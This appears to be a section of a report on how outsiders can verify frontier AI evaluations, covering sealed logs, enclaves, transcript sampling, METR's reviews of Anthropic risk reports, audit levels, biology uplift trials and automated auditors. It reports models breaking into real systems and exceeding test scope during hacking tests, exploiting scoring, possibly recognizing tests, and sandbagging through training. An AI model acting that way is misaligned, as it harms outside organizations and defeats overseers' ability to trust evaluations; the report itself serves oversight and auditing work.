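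An independent observer can cover some of these gaps by confirming the model version and set-up before the first attempt, checking the developer's computing records for unregistered attempts, and watching whether staff restart a failing run or give the agent a hint. Constant observation would take a long time, about 470 hours for GPT-6 Astra's 11 finished runs of Zero Energy. It would be more practical to have the observer present at the start and rely on the sealed log after that.

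Once the developer has sealed these logs, a number from the Randomness Beacon could also determine which ones an outsider reads in full, so the developer couldn't prepare only those. If the developer had falsified 5% of a large set of logs, a random sample of 59 would include at least one falsified log 95% of the time, though the outsider would still have to recognize it as false.

Blinding works well for people who judge attempts. METR's reviewers, for instance, could decide whether a suspicious run counts as a success without knowing which model produced it, though they might sometimes guess from its style. Red-teamers could also test two versions of a system, one with the old safeguards and one with the new, without knowing which was which.

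### Evidence of which model took the test

Neither a registration nor a sealed log shows that the developer tested the model it named. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights, but special hardware or cryptography can provide evidence of which model was tested without revealing the weights.

Some processors can create an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for AI evaluations that runs in Amazon's enclaves. The auditor and the developer check the attestation, then the auditor sends in the test and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with fingerprints of the model, the test code and the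 questions. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave, users can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

The prototype was slow and expensive because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) normally used for AI models. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, a pass through GPQA Diamond with 20,000 tokens per question would take 25 days. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

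The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had to be compressed to fit into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Compression caused part of this gap, so an attested score can understate what the full model can do. Users also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial of enclaves that the nonprofit ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI, using an open model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a 2026 pilot that used enclaves with a commercial model. The auditing organization AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts. The testers couldn't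 see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents double-blind evaluation mainly as a way to keep test questions out of training data. Developers would be able to allow tests that use private question sets the owners now refuse to share. But Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so an outsider who distrusts Google has less reason to be reassured. The model, Flash-Lite, is also one of Google's smaller ones. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

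Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a hardware company. The developer first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then computes a proof that those weights produced a particular output from a particular input. A checker can verify the proof in a few seconds or less, but producing it takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and gives proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At those rates, proving the same pass through GPQA Diamond would take between 22 hours and 41 days.

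The technology is improving quickly. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, *Sable* (2026) had produced them for a model with 32 billion parameters, taking at most a fortieth of the time per parameter and token that an earlier system needed. Part of the speedup came from a faster GPU. *Sable* doesn't yet guarantee that its proofs reveal nothing about the weights, and the developer of a closed model would probably require that guarantee.

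Checking only part of the computation is much faster than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, while its method, which checks one path through the network, took milliseconds. However, its proofs include some of the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried proofs of randomly chosen layers on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in a single run.

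*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to proving an evaluation result. It lets a developer prove that a committed model reaches a stated score on a stated set of texts, where the score could measure how well the model predicts them. An agent benchmark would be harder to cover, because the score also depends on the harness, the tools and the grader.

A result can be misleading even if the attestation is perfect. The developer could submit an early snapshot, or a model it had trained to do badly on dangerous biology, and the fingerprint would correctly identify the submitted model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building verification into AI chips, notes that keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to fail a specific test. Secrecy offers less protection if the developer trains the model to do badly on the whole subject.

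An attestation also can't make a poor test informative. An attested run of SecureBio's DNA synthesis test wouldn't show whether the model's design would work in a laboratory.

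## Checking the records and the reasoning instead of re-running

A finished evaluation leaves behind the model's answers or transcripts, a score for each attempt, the analysis code, and usually a report that draws a conclusion from them. A checker who can't repeat the test may still be able to re-score some of the attempts, recompute the result, question the staff who ran it, and assess whether the conclusion follows. These checks remain possible after the developer has withdrawn the model.

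### Reading a sample of transcripts

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of an agent's attempts and has scored 5% of them wrongly. If a checker picks *n* of them at random and reads them closely, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.95^*n*

If 5% of transcripts are scored wrongly, a checker who reads 40 at random has about an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the checker finds none, the error rate is probably below about 7%. If the checker finds one, the true rate could be from under 0.1% to 13%. A sample of this size is therefore good for detecting careless scoring but too small for correcting the score.

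The 87% figure holds only if the checker recognizes every mistake they read, which is optimistic for transcripts of agents that worked for hours. If the checker has a 70% chance of recognizing each mistake, the chance of finding at least one falls to 76%.

It also assumes that the checker chooses the sample and that the set of transcripts is complete. If the developer chooses the 40 transcripts, it can make the chance of finding a mistake as low as it likes. If 400 of the 500 wrongly scored transcripts are missing before the checker draws the sample, the chance falls to 34%. Transcripts can go missing without dishonesty. For example, a team may delete runs that crashed, and those may be the runs that the scoring program handled worst.

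When a developer reports that a model is too weak to be dangerous, the checker should draw more of the sample from the failed attempts, because successes wrongly marked as failures would undermine that claim. METR had the opposite concern with GPT-5.4, whose time horizon roughly halved once reviewers stopped counting passes the model obtained by exploiting the scoring.

### Rare events and missing transcripts

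Random sampling is a very poor way to find rare events. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). If each incident took up one transcript, a checker would have had to read about 89,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one incident.

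The AI agent Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

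Even a perfect outside check of the original 141,000 transcripts would have confirmed an incomplete count. The gap was found only because Anthropic was preparing material for an outside reader. The wider search is more reassuring, but it relied on Claude to judge other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

Records are easier to trust when the developer is not the only one holding them. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge and reported that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside a separate report from AISI. Both organizations had the transcripts of those runs, so either could have corrected a misleading description by the other.

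### Recomputing a result and questioning staff

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company uses its test results and safeguards to argue how dangerous its models are. The February 2026 report concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer.

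Re-analysis catches this kind of slip, but this one probably made little difference. If 20 people had taken the survey and all had seemed to answer no, the share of yes answers in a much larger staff could still have been as high as 14%. With 19 answers, the limit would be 15%.

METR found more serious problems in the reasoning. The survey had too few participants and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's argument also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

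METR had much more direct access to the underlying data later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The 1.9 alone does not show how much the estimate depended on choices in the analysis. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

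A correct number can also be described misleadingly. In its August 2026 public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was accurate, but only someone with the private figures could see how close the estimate was to two.

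Interviews can reveal how staff reached a decision when the documents record only the outcome. But employees may not know about a problem or may be reluctant to discuss it, and the company can influence whom the checker meets. METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September drew on an interview with one member of staff, a questionnaire, and 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 15 interviews and far more data, but it acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

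### METR's review of October 2026

The clearest example of a check on reasoning concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic's previous report rated it "very low".

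Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion that risk is low on eight claims. Anthropic claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some of the remaining problems. It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. No single test shows that risk is low, so a checker has to examine whether the claims together support that conclusion.

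In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section for METR using only the internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any of the text. It redacted nothing. After its feedback, the reviewers changed some wording and details but none of their conclusions.

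Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or to training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on a model's inability to do serious harm weakens with each more capable model, even if re-running every test in the report would give the same results.

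The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who checked only the public report, with equal care, would have judged the monitoring too favourably. The public can learn from the review that the examples lowered METR's opinion, but can't judge whether the lower opinion was justified.

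Earlier reviews drew on more than Anthropic's own account. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of taking harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. When METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it also used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from unreleased tests (METR, 2026). It reviewed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences (METR, 2026). The October 2026 review covered more capable models with less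 independent evidence.

### What a model report has to disclose

Most outsiders see only what a developer publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A report earns one point for each of the 28 criteria it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

Several criteria cover the information someone needs to check the records. For example, developers should state the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the score is. If people graded the answers, developers should describe the graders and how often they agreed. If a model graded them, developers should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. Other criteria cover what result would have shown the conclusion to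 be false, whether the developer committed to that in advance, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

In one example from the standard, a developer states in advance that a score below the novice average of 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has those skills and would require further tests. If the developer later called a score of 65% reassuring, any reader could see that it was contradicting its own rule, even without access to the model or the answers.

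Some details would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave these out of the report if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust that body as well, but they know which details it has seen.

The standard measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could satisfy all 28 criteria with a badly flawed test, as long as it described the flaws clearly enough for others to notice them. The first version covers question sets and similar benchmarks, and its criteria are not sufficient for uplift trials or red-teaming, where outsiders depend most on records. The report itself must also contain the information, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline given only in the benchmark's original paper.

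Audit Cards, a proposed format for evaluation reports, covers the circumstances of a test, including who the testers were, what access they had, how the developer chose them and who paid them. Staufer and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 reports they examined, from 2023 to early 2025, gave no information on the testers' selection or pay. Twelve described the testers' expertise, but only three described their background. Reports from the same company also varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 2, four documents from Google DeepMind had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44, so the company could evidently disclose more than it usually did.

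### How much confidence different levels of access can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how far readers can rely on an outside audit. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions through an online service; some internal information; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
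| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; sample logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; training records; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
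| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI companies and would probably gain work from the proposal, but they openly acknowledge the limits of the cheaper audits. At AAL-1, for example, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value.

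AAL-2 combines checking records with re-running evaluations. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. If the results match and the auditors chose which evaluations to repeat, the rest of the records become more believable.

METR's reviews don't fit neatly into these levels. In October 2026, its reviewers had a confidential document but did not use model access, which even an AAL-1 audit would include. The 11-week project had the interviews and internal data of an AAL-2 audit but focused on how much AI was speeding up research. Because the depth of scrutiny varies, the access behind each conclusion is a better guide to it than METR's name.

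*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and from the time available. It describes three degrees of disclosure for a developer's internal evaluations. At the lowest, the company makes assertions about its results, as OpenAI once did for METR by attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. The middle degree adds the method, sample size and confidence intervals, which are enough for a checker to criticize the reasoning. Only the highest degree includes full reports and red-teaming transcripts, so a checker with anything less can't re-score a red team's findings.

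Time limits how much of this material anyone can use. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer who spent an hour on each transcript, eight hours a day, would need a five-day week to read the 40 in the earlier example and would have no time left to question anyone about them. Companies could reduce the risk of leaks by using reading rooms on their own premises, accounts that expire automatically, and confidentiality agreements.

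### What the law lets outsiders see

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives outside evaluators the most explicit support. Companies that sign it agree to provide "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but does not specify what access is appropriate. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. This helps a regulator but doesn't entitle a university or a nonprofit to a company's transcripts.

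California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The paper scored 12 companies' frameworks between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. It found that many used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, so outsiders who read a framework may still be unable to show that the company has violated it.

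The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Even the original wording gave private checkers no right to see the records, and an outsider still mostly needs the developer's consent to see them.

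### When the developer made and selected the records

The main objection to checking records is that the developer produced them and decides which ones to share. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) extends this objection to the checkers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and too little independence for that role, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office building also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

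METR's defenders can cite its published criticism as evidence that it wasn't just trying to please Anthropic. It called the misalignment report far from adequate. In another review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR took no payment for the 11-week project, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

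METR also tries to make the developer's influence visible by negotiating the right to say whether the company removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the companies removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment, by contrast, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers have to take METR's main conclusions largely on trust.

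A statement about redactions also can't reveal a review that was never published. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October 2026, but if it had vetoed another review, the public might not know that the review existed. Announcing each review before it begins would help, because people could then ask what happened to it. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for METR's future work with Anthropic.

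The objection is strongest when a checker finds nothing wrong, because a developer that wants to hide a problem can leave out the records that show it. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are better at finding mistakes than fraud. The objection is weaker when the records count against the developer, as the withheld examples of monitoring did, since a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own weaknesses. Sealed logs and randomly chosen samples make it harder to select favorable records, and an outsider's own tests can expose records that don't match the test results.

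### What no record can show

Even complete and honest records describe only what the testers tried. A transcript may show that the elicitation was poor, for example because a tool kept crashing or the model ran out of tokens halfway through a task. But a checker can't tell from it what score the model would have reached with a working tool or more tokens. Models got further on AISI's simulated networks when they had more tokens, and nobody could have calculated the size of that improvement from transcripts that stopped at the lower limit.

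Developers can narrow this gap by testing under several conditions. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask for results from alternative set-ups. If a score rises steeply with each increase in effort, a reader can tell that the model's limit is probably higher. If the score levels off, the reader knows only that more of the same effort doesn't help. A better harness or further training might still raise it, but someone would have to run the model again to find out.

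## Repeatable tests as stand-ins for human trials and red-teaming

Saved records describe only the models that someone has already tested. Developers release new models every few months, and few of them could run an eight-week laboratory trial or hire a new red team for each one. A cheap, repeatable test might stand in for these expensive ones. Researchers first run both kinds of test on the same models, work out how the results relate, and afterwards re-run only the cheap one. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, makes the usual argument for cheap tests, that uplift studies are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model itself.

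### What would justify a stand-in

A repeatable test can stand in for a human trial or red-teaming only if the two sets of results move together across models. In the case of a trial, models that score higher on the test should also give people more help. This isn't guaranteed, and establishing it takes several models. By chance alone, two tests would rank three models in the same order one time in six, four models one time in 24, and five models one time in 120.

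Trials also rank models unreliably. Suppose a newer model truly raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points more than an older one does. If researchers tested each model in a trial the size of Active Site's, with similarly low success rates, the results would rank the two models in the wrong order about one time in five.

Even test scores that perfectly match the results of human trials can mislead, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Virology scores and the help models give novices in the laboratory could rise together for years for that reason alone. If a developer then trained a model heavily on virology questions, its score would jump, but novices might get hardly any more help from it. Researchers therefore have to re-check the link between scores and help as models change, especially when developers change how they train them.

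How closely a stand-in's scores must track trial results depends on the claim. A stand-in that ranks models correctly could show that a new model probably helps novices no more than an older one that has been through a trial, but not what share of novices would succeed with a model that beats all the earlier ones. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims that supports. A score on written questions directly supports only a claim about answering such questions.

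### Virology questions and the laboratory trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. As a stand-in for the Active Site trial, those questions would have overstated how much o3 would help novices in a laboratory. The AI group had o3 from the first day, along with other leading models, but did no better on the core tasks than the group with the internet alone. Before the trial, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete those tasks, according to Hong and colleagues.

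This comparison shows that a model can beat experts on the questions without having a large effect in the laboratory, but a single comparison is not enough to establish whether results on the two tests are correlated.

Results for more than one model are scarce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists two Anthropic trials from 2025 that scored written protocols and measured an uplift of 1.82-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold for a later model. Models' scores on biology questions were rising too, but two unrelated tests have an even chance of ranking any two models in the same order. Written protocols are themselves a stand-in for laboratory work.

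### Novices working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, the same month as the laboratory trial, found a much larger effect. It tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Over two months, the ten participants without scientific training alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Most of the 47 with scientific training did a single computing task, either with AI or with the internet alone. The AI users could choose among several models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

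| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| ABC-Bench, one DNA design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

Overall, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.5-fold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. AI made no clear difference on Long-Form Virology, perhaps because everyone received the scientific paper the task was based on.

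The comparison with experts may make the novices look better than they were, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Some novices also had experience evaluating AI models, which people new to AI would lack. Only ten people answered the written questions, so one or two unusually good AI users could have raised the average noticeably.

The laboratory result is still very different. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%. Active Site measured 5.2%, and the upper end of its 95% interval corresponds to about 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, because they measure different things. Using a repeatable test as a stand-in for a human trial depends on that comparison,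 so anyone who relies on one first has to explain why the results differ.

### Why the results differ

The small size of the trial explains only part of the contrast. With 153 people, it would have detected an odds ratio of 4.16 more than 80% of the time. But it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so AI may have given novices a modest benefit in the laboratory as well as a large one at the computer.

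Another explanation is that written questions miss hands-on skill. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle cells and equipment. But AI's clearest benefit was on a hands-on task, growing cells, which the AI group managed about six days earlier than the internet group and in fewer attempts. On the DNA task, many people in the AI group used materials or a method that couldn't have worked, however skilled they were.

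In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, and all three runs produced the right product. The model had done worse in the benchmark's simulation, so the simulation underestimated it here. The conditions differed somewhat, because in the laboratory the researchers kept showing the model its error messages until the instructions ran. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

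Laboratory work also requires a long series of correct decisions, while most question sets score each answer separately. If a model gives good advice on 90% of decisions and a procedure needs 20 independent ones, only about 12% of its complete plans will be free of mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests complete plans for copying DNA, similarly reports that models can simulate many of the individual steps but don't reliably combine them into a plan that would work. The faulty plans usually look complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistake, so a novice may spend a week following one.

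Novices may also get less from a model than it can provide. In the computer-based study, the best model working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices using AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what has gone wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. This weakness doesn't show up in a question set because experts write the questions. However, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so novices would probably need to prompt better, not just more often.

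A different trial design could help separate these explanations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck.

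Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the work into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one. In the Active Site trial, people who couldn't grow cells never got to try making the virus. With separate segments, researchers could compare scores on questions about a step with people's success at that step. They might find that a question set is a good stand-in for testing how people plan an experiment but a poor one for testing how they carry it out.

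### Trials every six months

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the laboratory trial, proposes using both kinds of test. Developers would keep running question sets on each new model. About every six months, a laboratory trial of several current models would check whether the question sets were still a good guide. AI companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. If people needed constant evidence for a time, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models came out.

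Righetti's condition is that developers can reverse their release decisions to a meaningful degree, which rules out open-weight models. With a closed model, a somewhat higher risk until the next trial may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if a few months of exposure could do intolerable harm.

The plan seems sensible, but trials the size of Active Site's would check the link only roughly, because they could easily miss a doubling of novices' success. If frontier models kept coming out as fast as they did during the first trial, developers would have to judge about 13 new models in six months by a link nobody had re-checked. Righetti doesn't say how far scores could rise before a new trial became urgent. One possible rule is to bring the next trial forward when a model scores well above every model in the last one.

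A laboratory trial is also an imperfect standard for judging question sets. Righetti notes that it may underestimate how much a model helps in the real world, since people can take months to learn to use a model well and other companies may build useful tools on top of it. The 2025 trial also tested only novices, so a link between scores on virology questions and novices' success wouldn't be enough to show whether a model helps teams of experts design new weapons. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run.

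Some developers use an intermediate test. In its small Beam trial, for example, Reflection had the novices' plans graded against 14 elements that a working protocol should contain. Reflection acknowledges that this grading doesn't measure laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until those trials produce results, nobody can say how well the 14 elements predict success in a laboratory.

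### When a question set stops being useful

A model that scores well below human experts on a question set probably can't replace an expert, so a low score is reassuring. Scores stop being reassuring once models pass the experts, which Righetti says usually happens within months. Leading models score more than twice as high as experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test can still distinguish between models, but it no longer supports the argument that they know too little to be dangerous.

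Later, as scores approach the maximum, the set also stops distinguishing between models. If every new model scores between 96% and 98%, most of the differences may be run-to-run variation. The scores would barely change even if each new model gave novices more help.

Harder tests already exist. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gives agents a laboratory's records up to a real decision and has them choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with margins of error of about 7 or 8 points either way because each agent tried only 20 tasks, once each. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they weren't using. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice probably couldn't.

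OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another successor, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests often use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which are tidier than what people see in a laboratory. Using raw data makes the test more like real lab work, but it still doesn't show whether a novice would benefit.

A new test has no record of agreement with laboratory trials. Researchers could build that record quickly by running the test on the models from earlier trials, but only while those models remain available. Otherwise, they could run the old and new tests side by side on current models. This would show how well the new test agrees with the old one, whose agreement with laboratory trials was already uncertain.

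### Automated auditors

The main candidate to stand in for human red-teaming is an automated auditor, an AI model that probes another model for bad behaviour. In Petri, a widely used tool of this kind, a person writes a short instruction such as "find out whether this coding agent cheats on impossible tasks". The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use, adapting its approach over dozens of turns. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores the behaviour, usually from 1 to 10.

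An outside checker can repeat the whole procedure with the same instructions and models. The conversations will differ from run to run, as they do in agent benchmarks, but the checker can run many audits and compare the averages. The checker doesn't have to recruit experts or worry that they remember the previous search.

The averages depend heavily on how testers set up the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave auditors different background material and ran about 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target, material and behaviour. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5 for cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 if the auditor could also read transcripts of Grok 4.5 on a related benchmark. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, access to an existing software project reduced the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

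Chance can't explain changes of that size. Judging from the published intervals, there is only a 5% chance that two batches of 20 audits with no extra material would differ by more than about 1.1 points in the first case, or 1.6 in the second. Scores also depended on the auditor. Without extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 with one auditor and 4.8 with the other.

The transcripts contributed little. Giving the auditor only a summary of the related benchmark produced most of the increase, perhaps because the summary suggested ways to tempt the target into cheating. The increase also disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the same behaviour in different terms. Neither the transcripts nor the summary had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours they tested, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad ideas. A checker who copies the whole set-up can therefore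 confirm a score, but the score only describes the model under that particular auditor.

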